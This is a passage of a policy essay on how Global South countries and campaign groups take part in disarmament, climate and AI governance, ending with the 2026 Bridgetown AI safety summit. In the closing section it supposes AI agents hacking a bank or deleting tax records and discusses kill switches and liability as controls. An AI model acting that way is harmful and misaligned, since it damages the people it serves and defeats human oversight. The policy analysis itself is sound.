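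These figures are about a decade old. *Patterns of participation in multilateral disarmament forums* (Hugo and Egeland, 2020), a later study of 24 meetings, found that overall attendance grew only slowly between 2015 and 2018. It counted registered delegates, as Article 36 mostly did, and some of them never attend.

Much of the difference is due to having an office nearby. Nineteen countries and territories had no diplomatic mission in Geneva, and only one of them took part in the May 2016 session. A small mission may have one diplomat covering disarmament, health and trade. When chairs split a meeting into parallel groups to settle a text, as they did at the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a delegation of one can follow only one group. Civil society can't follow any of them, as Reaching Critical Will (2015), which monitors these meetings, complained.

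Activists also need a visa to enter Geneva, which is in Europe's Schengen area. Schengen countries refused nearly half the short-stay visa applications from Nigeria in 2024, about three times the average refusal rate for all applicants.

Poverty doesn't fully explain which countries turn up, because the same countries take part much more in some forums than in others. Minor (2016), in *Event*, lists the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions among the most equal, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments negotiate over autonomous weapons, among the least. At the same event, a Lebanese diplomat, Ahmad Arafa, said that governments with few staff have to set priorities, and that they take part more when organisers present a weapon as a humanitarian problem that affects them. Talks on "frontier model evaluation" will probably struggle to attract these governments,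 while talks on cyberattacks against hospitals might not.

Attendance also reveals little about which individuals speak. Delegations from poorer countries included fewer women than those from rich countries. At a 2014 meeting on autonomous weapons, all 17 invited experts were men.

### What campaigns have tried

The most common reform is to give Southern groups seats on the committee that runs a campaign. When the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, its ten-member steering group included an African council of religious leaders and a Latin American network, SEHLAC. Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 with nine steering members, none of them based in a developing country, and later added SEHLAC. SEHLAC's seat may have helped persuade Latin American and Caribbean governments to call for a treaty in 2023, but nobody seems to have tested this, and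 those governments had already backed disarmament for decades.

Paying for travel is simpler, but it helps only the people whose trips are funded. The 2016 nuclear talks had a sponsorship programme for the May session, but only one country without a Geneva mission attended. Article 36's *Briefing for UN General Assembly First Committee on disarmament and development* recommends combining sponsorship with training and changes to the length and location of meetings. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) already runs a training course, which 47 diplomats from 38 countries attended in 2024, according to its *Effective, inclusive participation can offer a path out of paralysis*.

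Organisers can also hold meetings in the Global South. In a letter that Slater (2015) reposted, a campaigner from the Pacific wrote that island states couldn't afford to attend every meeting in the northern hemisphere. Abolition 2000, an anti-nuclear network, held its 2007 assembly in French Polynesia, which the campaigner called an excellent way to reach Pacific groups. Some large charities moved their headquarters for similar reasons, ActionAid to Johannesburg and Oxfam International to Nairobi. Oxfam still gets most of its money from its branches in rich countries.

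Pooled funds have shifted more money than any of these reforms. Several donors pay into one fund, which handles the paperwork and makes grants within a country. In 2024 the UN's pooled humanitarian funds gave $329 million directly to 336 local and national organisations, according to Humanitarian Action's *Funding for Local and National Actors*. That was a record 35 per cent of the funds' spending, well above the 25 per cent target, though they handle only a small part of the world's humanitarian aid.

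The success was also fragile. In 2026 the United States put $2 billion into the funds, more than twice what the funds had spent in 2024. Usher (2026) reports in *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion's share of humanitarian pooled funds* that UN agencies received most of the money and local groups' direct share fell sharply. The UN has promised to raise that share in the next round.

Northern organisations have generally been more willing to share seats on coordinating bodies than to share money. Oxfam America finds that local groups now sit on aid coordination bodies much more often, while progress on funding remains "slow and uneven". A seat gives a group less influence when it depends on the other members for its budget.

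### Who runs the AI campaigns

The AI campaigns closely resemble the early landmine campaign. The table compares the leaders with the participants from the G77, excluding China.

| Text | Who runs it | Southern participants |
|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call | nonprofits in France and the United States | at least 15 of about 100 organisations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | an American nonprofit | unknown |
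| Finland and Norway's call | two European governments | 5 of 20 governments |
| Paris Call | the French government | 1 of 6 governments |
| July 2026 joint statement | two Southern coalitions | coalitions of 45 and 26 organisations |

Southern groups ask for different things when they run the campaign themselves. The July statement included demands for public computing power and a moratorium on spyware, neither of which appears in the first four texts. The Red Lines organisers do list mass surveillance as a practice governments might ban, but signing their call does not give a group like Paradigm Initiative a vote on which red lines the organisers promote next.

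Northern campaign groups can have far more money than their Southern partners. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. That is more than a fifth of what the UN hopes to raise for AI capacity in all developing countries. An institute with that much money can pay for its own polls, advertisements and lobbyists, so it can campaign without the agreement of a Southern partner.

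Southern arguments about AI safety often reach officials through Northern institutions. Wiaterek and colleagues, for example, published their case for safety spending through a Washington think tank. One of them, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper on "bystander" countries, was affiliated with Oxford University.

Nobody seems to have studied how these campaigns make decisions internally. The organisers could easily publish some of the evidence, such as who drafted each text, who sits on the steering group and what share of the budget goes to Southern partners.

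### Southern-led AI safety organisations

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and publishes its own work on catastrophic risks from AI. A skeptic could use Bob's theory to argue that donors' interests influenced this focus. American donors care about catastrophic AI risk, so an African group that works on it may raise money more easily than one that studies local-language errors or data workers' pay.

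ILINA's research doesn't fit very well with the view that the group was only trying to please donors in California. Its researchers proposed taxing data labelling, and they later gave the loss of export jobs and the survival of dictators as much attention as uncontrolled AI. A group trying only to please those donors would probably have written something more conventional.

The newer and broader Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026 at the Indian government's AI summit in Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch session. The founders are a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps, a University of Chicago programme that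 works in India.

Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that civil society groups close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a health chatbot that might miss an emergency because, in some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken says something that translates literally as "thrown away water".

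The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to improve incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

None of them concerns superintelligence, loss of control or a limit on frontier models. Digital Futures Lab and the head of the Global Center on AI Governance both signed the Red Lines call, so the founders don't reject such limits. But when Southern organisations chose their own safety agenda, they began with failures in systems that people already use. They also plan to lobby together in international forums, where they could become gatekeepers themselves.

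Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only Global South member of the international group of government AI safety institutes, although Singapore, a G77 member, also belongs. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Coordination may be hard if the networks apply to the same few donors.

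### Whether Southern organisations are any closer to the public

The network's founders include an elite engineering institute and a programme of an American university. Representatives of Microsoft and the Gates Foundation spoke at the launch, and an official from India's AI Mission said his team had helped develop the idea. A farmer in Bihar could reasonably question whether this network is more representative than a nonprofit in Paris.

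Southern NGOs often depend on foreign money because they have little experience of raising it at home. Duck of Minerva's *Market Values* describes research on local human rights groups, which found that most turned to foreign donors, who were already interested, because this was easier than starting from nothing to raise money from fellow citizens.

Foreign funding makes Southern campaign groups politically vulnerable. In a report on anti-corruption movements, the Carnegie Endowment warned that expert NGOs lack "people power" and that opponents can attack them as foreign-sponsored. India's government has cancelled the foreign-funding licences of more than 20,000 organisations over the past 15 years or so. An Indian group that took American money to argue for limits on Indian AI would be an easy target, even if its argument were sound.

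The objection is a good reason not to treat any NGO's signature as the voice of its country, but it doesn't justify leaving Southern groups out, since Northern NGOs also have wealthy donors and university-educated staff. A Kenyan researcher at least lives under Kenyan law and uses Kenyan hospitals, so a bad rule would affect the researcher too.

Carnegie recommends that expert groups build a mass following or ally with organisations that have one. Nairobi would be a good place to try this for AI. It has ILINA's researchers, and in May 2023 more than 150 people who had labelled data and moderated content for companies such as OpenAI and Meta voted there to form a union. A joint demand from the researchers and the union would be much harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few experts. A hostile minister could still call it foreign, though, because the moderators have had help from a British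 legal nonprofit.

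## How small states led on nuclear weapons and climate

Even a government with almost no army and very little trade can vote at the UN, propose the text of a treaty and take another country to court, which a union or a campaign group cannot do. Since 2013, small and middle-sized countries have used all three against the nuclear powers and the biggest polluters. Some of these efforts led to treaties, but one court case ended before the judges had considered the main argument.

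A campaign can succeed in three ways. It can change how governments and official documents describe a problem. It can change the law, by getting countries to take on new obligations or a court to clarify existing ones. It can also change the conduct of the countries that own the weapons or emit the gases. On nuclear weapons, small states have changed the language and the law, but no nuclear power has dismantled a warhead as a result.

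### Where their influence comes from

Small states' simplest source of influence is how many of them there are. The twelve Pacific island members of the UN have about 13 million people and twelve votes in the General Assembly, while India and China have nearly three billion people and two votes. Having more votes helps only where a majority can decide. UN climate conferences work by consensus, so Tuvalu can object to a text but can't join other small states to outvote larger ones.

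Countries that have suffered harm, or expect to, also have a moral standing that is hard to dismiss in public. In October 2009 the cabinet of the Maldives met underwater, in diving gear, to show what rising seas could do to the country. At the Copenhagen climate conference that December, small island states wanted a 1.5°C limit on warming, money for adaptation and a legally binding agreement. *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Corneloup and Mol, 2014) found that these states relied especially on moral claims and secured "a surprisingly large part" of their agenda, mostly through coalitions with other governments and with campaigners. The final accord promised money and mentioned 1.5°C for later review, but it was not binding.

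Small states can also draw on the power of others. Betzold (2010), in *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, examined how the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) used outside sources of power to shape the climate talks of 1990 to 1997 much more than its members' own power would have predicted. For example, environmental lawyers in London advised the alliance, which in 1994 proposed the first draft of a climate protocol. The draft would have required rich countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, those countries promised cuts of about 5 per cent, with a deadline several years later, so the islands had more influence on the form of the agreement than on its targets.

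The Observatoire du multilatéralisme points out that small island states also gain influence by pooling their resources in AOSIS and by belonging to the larger G77.

### From humanitarian conferences to a nuclear ban

The nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate on disarmament, but other countries could not force them to. After 2010, a group of governments began what NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, calls the humanitarian initiative. They asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people instead of debating whether nuclear weapons keep the peace. This suited small countries, because a diplomat from Samoa can discuss burns, fallout and famine without classified information about missiles. Norway held the initiative's first conference in Oslo in March 2013, where participants concluded that no government or aid agency could cope with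 the aftermath of a nuclear explosion.

Mexico hosted the second conference in the state of Nayarit in February 2014. Reaching Critical Will counted at least 20 delegations there that explicitly called for a ban, including Costa Rica and six Pacific countries: Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Tuvalu. The Mexican chair then called for a legally binding instrument and described the meeting as "the point of no return", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*. Other governments did not have to approve the chair's summary, so Mexico could announce a goal that the conference had not negotiated.

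Austria used a similar method. At the end of the third conference, in Vienna that December, it read out a national pledge to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons and invited other countries to join, which more than 120 eventually did. Latin American and Caribbean heads of state and government supported the pledge, as the Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez recalls in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Interview with Ambassador Elayne Whyte Goméz* (2022).

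The campaign's supporters also needed a forum where the nuclear powers had no veto. The UN's permanent disarmament conference in Geneva works by consensus and had negotiated nothing since 1996. In December 2015 the General Assembly therefore voted to set up a working group open to all countries, which met for 15 days in 2016 under a Thai chair, according to UNIDIR's *The 2016 Open-ended Working Group* (2016). Nine countries from regions that had already banned nuclear weapons, including Argentina, Brazil and Costa Rica, proposed starting negotiations in 2017. PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, reported that a group of countries seemed ready to go ahead even without the nuclear powers.

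Fiji's ambassador, Nazhat Khan, told the Open-Ended Working Group on Nuclear Disarmament that Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Samoa and Tuvalu had submitted a paper on a ban treaty and "its necessary elements" (Khan (2016), in *Statement by Ambassador Nazhaat.S.Khan on Open-Ended Working Group on Nuclear Disarmament*). These five Pacific countries have about 1.2 million people between them.

Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador, presided over about four weeks of negotiations in New York in 2017. Costa Rica had abolished its army in the late 1940s, so nobody could accuse her of protecting an arsenal. The Netherlands, a NATO member, cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2022). The table shows how much support each step had. The attendance figures for Oslo and Nayarit come from the European Leadership Network, and the committee vote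 comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

| Step | Date | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo conference | March 2013 | 128 attended |
| Nayarit conference | February 2014 | 146 attended |
| Vienna conference | December 2014 | 158 attended |
| Assembly committee votes to negotiate a ban | October 2016 | 123 for, 38 against, 16 abstaining |
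| Full Assembly confirms the decision | December 2016 | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstaining |
| Negotiators adopt the treaty | July 2017 | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining |
| Full members of the treaty | November 2026 | 75 |

Developing countries had help from European states. Norway started the conferences, though it later boycotted the negotiations. Austria and Ireland were among the leading sponsors of the 2016 resolution, along with Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Small states led parts of the work, with support from middle-sized countries that had larger diplomatic services.

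### What the ban has changed

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, bars its members from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It now has 75 members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reports that the combined number of members and signatories passed half of the world's countries in September 2025, when it reached 99. It has grown by two since then.

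None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, have not joined either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) reports that all 54 African countries support the treaty, that 33 of Europe's 47 oppose it, and that all nine nuclear powers are investing heavily in their arsenals.

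The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons required little change from most of the countries that negotiated it. Global Issues' *A Transformational Moment in Nuclear & International Affairs?* (2017) noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred them from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa and Kazakhstan, two members that once had such weapons on their territory, had given them up in the 1990s.

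The last three conferences to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, but the ban on nuclear weapons is a poor explanation for these failures. The first came in 2015, before anyone had negotiated the ban, and in 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text because of its references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The ban may still have made relations worse. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents call the ban divisive and say it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

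Supporters expect the ban treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful. There are some signs of this. In 2018, a large Dutch pension fund, ABP, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In October 2020, as the treaty approached the 50 ratifications it needed, the Associated Press reported that the United States had written to members asking them to withdraw, which suggests that American officials thought the treaty would make some difference.

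The landmine ban suggests that shame can restrain even governments that haven't joined a treaty, but less so when they feel threatened. The United States never joined the ban but almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines anyway. In 2024, however, it decided to send some to Ukraine, and five European countries bordering Russia have since left the treaty.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed on an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). This help could become the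 treaty's first clear practical benefit. Members can provide it without the consent of any nuclear power, but most of them don't have the money.

### The Marshall Islands in court

Few countries have a stronger moral claim to speak on nuclear weapons than the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 of them between 1946 and 1958. Yet the Ban Monitor lists it as undecided about the ban treaty. Despite the harm it suffered, its freedom to act is limited because it depends on the United States for its defence and much of its budget.

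In April 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed countries at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The ICJ can judge a country only with its consent. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its authority in advance, but the other six did not agree to appear. The Marshall Islands argued that the three were failing their duty to negotiate on disarmament, and asked the judges to order them to comply within a year, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

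The judges never decided whether that was true. On 5 October 2016 they dismissed all three cases on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. For a dispute to exist, they held, the accused country must have been aware, or have been unable to be unaware, that the other side opposed its conduct. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains why the Marshall Islands' evidence against Britain fell short:

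- In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged the nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" on disarmament. The judges read this as encouragement, not as an accusation.
- At Nayarit in February 2014 its delegate had said that countries with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. But Britain was not at the conference, and the delegate had not specified what Britain had done wrong.
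- Britain and the Marshall Islands had voted differently on UN disarmament resolutions. The judges thought that such votes could not prove a legal dispute, because a resolution may contain many separate proposals.
- The lawsuit itself did not count, because the dispute had to exist before it.

The vote on Britain's objection was eight to eight, and the court's president, Ronny Abraham of France, broke the tie. The votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. In a dissent, Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf wrote that the majority had invented the awareness requirement and that the cited precedents did not support it.

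In *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, the legal scholar Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez went further and accused the court of having "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The judges' nationalities lend this some support. Six of the eight who sided with Britain came from nuclear-armed countries (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States), and the other two came from Italy and Japan, which are under American nuclear protection. None of the eight on the other side came from a nuclear-armed country. But this doesn't show that anyone voted out of loyalty. Abraham said he had once had reservations about the court's strict approach to disputes but felt bound by its recent decisions.

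The Marshall Islands could have tried to fix the defect in its case by sending each government a letter accusing it of a specific breach, waiting for a reply and suing again. But the court can hear a case against a country only with that country's consent, which the country can withdraw. In February 2017, after its close call, Britain excluded cases about nuclear weapons from its consent unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented.

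On the day of the judgments, John Burroughs, one of the Marshall Islands' lawyers, published *Changing the Landscape* (2016), a paper about the separate campaign to ban nuclear weapons. He wrote that the humanitarian conferences and the working group had "changed the landscape", although every nuclear-armed country was maintaining and modernising its weapons. Negotiators adopted the ban nine months later.

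### How 1.5°C got into the Paris Agreement

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister who had brought the nuclear cases, was more successful on climate. The Marshall Islands belongs to AOSIS, which had 39 members and five observers during the 2015 Paris conference. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) puts these countries at 20 per cent of UN membership and about 5 per cent of the world's population. The population figure is too high, since they have roughly 65 million people, or less than 1 per cent. Ourbak had worked with low-lying countries for the French presidency of the conference, so the account is well informed but probably sympathetic to them.

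The alliance had three red lines for Paris: recognition of small islands as especially vulnerable, a 1.5°C limit on warming, and a separate place in the agreement for "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries can no longer avoid by adapting. Most governments had settled on 2°C, but the extra half degree could make low-lying atolls uninhabitable.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had been asking for a 1.5°C limit on warming since 2008. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference, it secured an official review in which scientists and negotiators compared that limit with 2°C, and the final report mentioned 1.5°C. AOSIS also won over African and Asian countries, so more than a hundred governments supported 1.5°C by the time the 2015 Paris conference opened. The major emitters were still very reluctant to accept it.

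De Brum had meanwhile been bringing ministers from rich and poor countries together in private. During the second week in Paris they announced themselves as the High Ambition Coalition, which included the European Union, the United States and dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Brazil joined a day before the end. The coalition made it much harder for China, India or Saudi Arabia to claim that all developing countries opposed the target. The United States and the EU had their own reasons for joining. They wanted China and India to accept more of the burden and did not mind dividing the G77.

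In the final text, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands also got a separate article on loss and damage. In return, they had to accept a sentence in the accompanying decision that ruled out using the article as a basis for liability or compensation. They did not get the special access to adaptation grants they had asked for.

Small islands also helped to bring the agreement into force. This required ratification by 55 parties with 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The 39 members of AOSIS could supply up to 71 per cent of the necessary parties but almost none of the emissions. Fiji ratified first, followed by the Marshall Islands, Palau and the Maldives, and they then pressed the large emitters to ratify too. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after the Paris conference.

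The 1.5°C target influenced national goals as well as the wording of the Paris Agreement. Governments in Paris invited the UN's climate science panel to study the target, and the panel reported in 2018 that meeting it would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by around 2050. Many governments then adopted that date. The UN Environment Programme calculates that expected warming this century has fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C at the time of Paris to about 2.8°C under current policies. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably explain more of this fall than diplomacy does, although government targets helped to create the markets that lowered their prices.

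Global emissions are still close to their record, and the world is on course to pass 1.5°C, as UN Secretary-General Guterres said in Barbados in November (allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026)). Warming of 2.8°C would still be a disaster for the lowest islands, though a smaller one than 3.5°C.

### Vanuatu's question to the court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu suggested that Pacific governments ask the ICJ what international law requires of countries on climate change. Vanuatu, which has about 330,000 people, took up the idea with help from a law firm in Guam. Vanuatu's president was still gathering support at the climate summit of November 2022, according to PINA's *Vanuatu President seeks support for ICJ resolution at climate summit* (2022). In March 2023 the General Assembly agreed to put the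 question to the court. More than 130 countries sponsored the request, and none demanded a vote.

Vanuatu asked for an advisory opinion, which avoids most of the obstacles that defeated the Marshall Islands. Advisory proceedings have no defendant, so no government can refuse to appear or complain that nobody warned it. A majority in the General Assembly is enough to send the question to the court, but the court's answer isn't binding.

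The court replied unanimously in July 2025, with the support of three judges, from France, China and India, who had upheld Britain's objection in the Marshall Islands' case. It held that countries have a legal obligation to protect the environment from greenhouse gas emissions. Depending on the circumstances, a country that breaches this obligation may have to stop, promise not to do it again and make full reparation, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). The court also treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, which gave legal weight to the words AOSIS had won in 2015 in a clause about pursuing efforts.

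Vanuatu then asked the Assembly to follow up. Its first draft, in February 2026, demanded full compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The Assembly adopted the final version on 20 May after long arguments over amendments. The main requests that allAfrica describes in it are milder: countries should take all possible steps to avoid significant harm to the climate, keep their existing pledges and cooperate in good faith.

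The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those opposed. All four had let the 2023 request, which put a question to judges, pass without a vote, so their opposition appeared once the subject became what countries owe. Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons similarly declined as the commitments became more specific.

Lawyers expect the resolution to be a reference point for future climate cases, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. That could matter more than the vote, because a national judge whose constitution or statutes protect people from environmental harm can use the court's reasoning without waiting for diplomats to agree, and can issue orders that the government has to follow.

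### The collapse in Antalya

The next climate conference, COP31, took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Vanuatu wanted the court's opinion to guide the talks (PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026)). The talks were the longest of any UN climate conference and ended on 22 November without the "Antalya Pact", the overall agreement the hosts had proposed.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the Antalya pact in the final hours. The pact contained no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition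 away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance.

The two accounts are compatible. Developing countries were divided, as they had been in Paris, and some of the most vulnerable again sided with Europe on fossil fuels. But this time the alliance had lost its largest member, because the United States had left the Paris Agreement in January. The islands' European allies were also less helpful on finance, where rich countries were resisting a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Fiji's chief negotiator had explained after the previous year's conference that small islands need finance as well as a fossil fuel phase-out, because calls for a phase-out mean little without predictable finance and accessible technology (Islands Business' *Defending ambition in Belém*).

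AOSIS has also become harder to hold together. Betzold, Castro and Weiler found in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* that growth in the number of issues and negotiating groups has affected its cohesion. Its members include Singapore, a rich financial centre, and Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the world. These two agree more easily on sea level than on who should receive money.

Some work continued outside the consensus rule. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions promoted plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, also reports momentum behind voluntary initiatives on oceans and mountains. Countries can join such schemes and act without Saudi Arabia's agreement, but the schemes don't require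 Saudi Arabia to do anything.

### Scoring words, law and conduct

The table scores each campaign from 0 (no visible change) to 2 (a large change). The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably score several campaigns a point higher or lower.

| Campaign | Words | Law | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | 2: a majority of countries have signed or joined a total ban | 1: binds 75 countries, nearly all of which had already renounced the weapons | 0: all nine nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals |
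| Marshall Islands cases | 0: no lasting change in official language | 0: dismissed, after which Britain narrowed its consent | 0: no change |
| 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement | 2: replaced 2°C as the usual benchmark | 1: in a binding treaty, but each country sets its own target | 1: expected warming has fallen, though not to 1.5°C |
| Vanuatu's advisory opinion | 2: climate action described as a legal duty | 1: not binding, but useful in other courts | 0: no clear effect after 16 months |

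The score of 0 in law for the Marshall Islands' cases is generous, because it is now harder to sue Britain over nuclear weapons. The conduct score for Vanuatu's campaign is the most likely to rise, since climate lawsuits take years.

Only the 1.5°C campaign scores above 0 on conduct, and it scores below 2. It was the only campaign in which the countries that had to change helped write the agreement, and many of them had their own reasons to want cheaper energy and cleaner air. To secure their participation, the islands had to settle for efforts towards 1.5°C and give up any claim to compensation under the new article. The nuclear negotiators made no such concessions. They could agree on a total ban in four weeks because no nuclear-armed country took part, which also meant that no participant had nuclear weapons to give up.

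## Whether small states can lead on AI

Almost none of the small states that want limits on frontier AI build it themselves, which puts them in much the same position as the countries that negotiated the nuclear ban. Their most visible attempt to lead so far was the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados has about 280,000 people and no frontier AI laboratory. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) announced the meeting on 31 October, only about three weeks ahead. It isn't clear whether Prime Minister Mottley or Secretary-General Guterres proposed it, but Mottley was an obvious partner. She had asked the General Assembly for rules that every state could help to shape, and had spent years promoting the Bridgetown Initiative, a plan to reform international finance. A speech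 published by the Barbados Prime Minister's Office (2024) called it "a serious reform for changing the rules of the game". Barbados also chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which has 77 member countries.

The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. President Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

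The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. That made the meeting easier to hold but removed the subject on which developing countries have the strongest record of voting for limits.

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley told reporters that participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

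Guterres used the summit to ask UN members for a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, as quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would contain:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
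- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries to put all this into practice

Human rights are not on the list, although Guterres had named them as one of four priorities for AI governance in July (杨, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*). The Southern coalitions that want a moratorium on spyware would probably notice the omission.

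None of this is binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and said countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, almost a year after he leaves office. He said he would advise his successor that humanity has to control AI properly to keep control of its world, but the successor doesn't have to follow that advice.

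### Who pays, and who can switch a model off

Mottley's own demands were more specific. In Bridgetown, she was asked whether a frontier laboratory should compensate a Barbadian bank that its AI agent had hacked, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, adding that the kill switch "has to be a condition of the sale."

These two demands protect against different dangers. A buyer's switch works on AI that Barbados has bought, so if a model in the tax office starts deleting records, the government can end its access. The switch would not stop an agent that attacks a Barbadian bank from a data centre in Texas, because no Barbadian contract covers that agent. Liability would at least cover that case, though only after the damage.

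Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title quotes an objection to such switches, that a country can turn off AI at home and still be overwhelmed by superintelligence built in the United States. American lawmakers are better placed to create a switch. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Nationnews, 2026) reports that in July some of them sought a government power to order companies to turn off AI tools that threaten the public. Barbados might gain more from a right to ask Washington to use such a power than from a switch of its own.

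Liability has practical problems too. The bank would have to prove whose agent attacked it, and the company would hold most of the evidence. A Barbadian court could order the company to pay, but if the company had no assets in Barbados, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. A contract could solve part of this by requiring the company to accept Barbadian jurisdiction and carry insurance. But such a contract would help only the customer who signed it, so a bank that had bought nothing from the company would need a statute.

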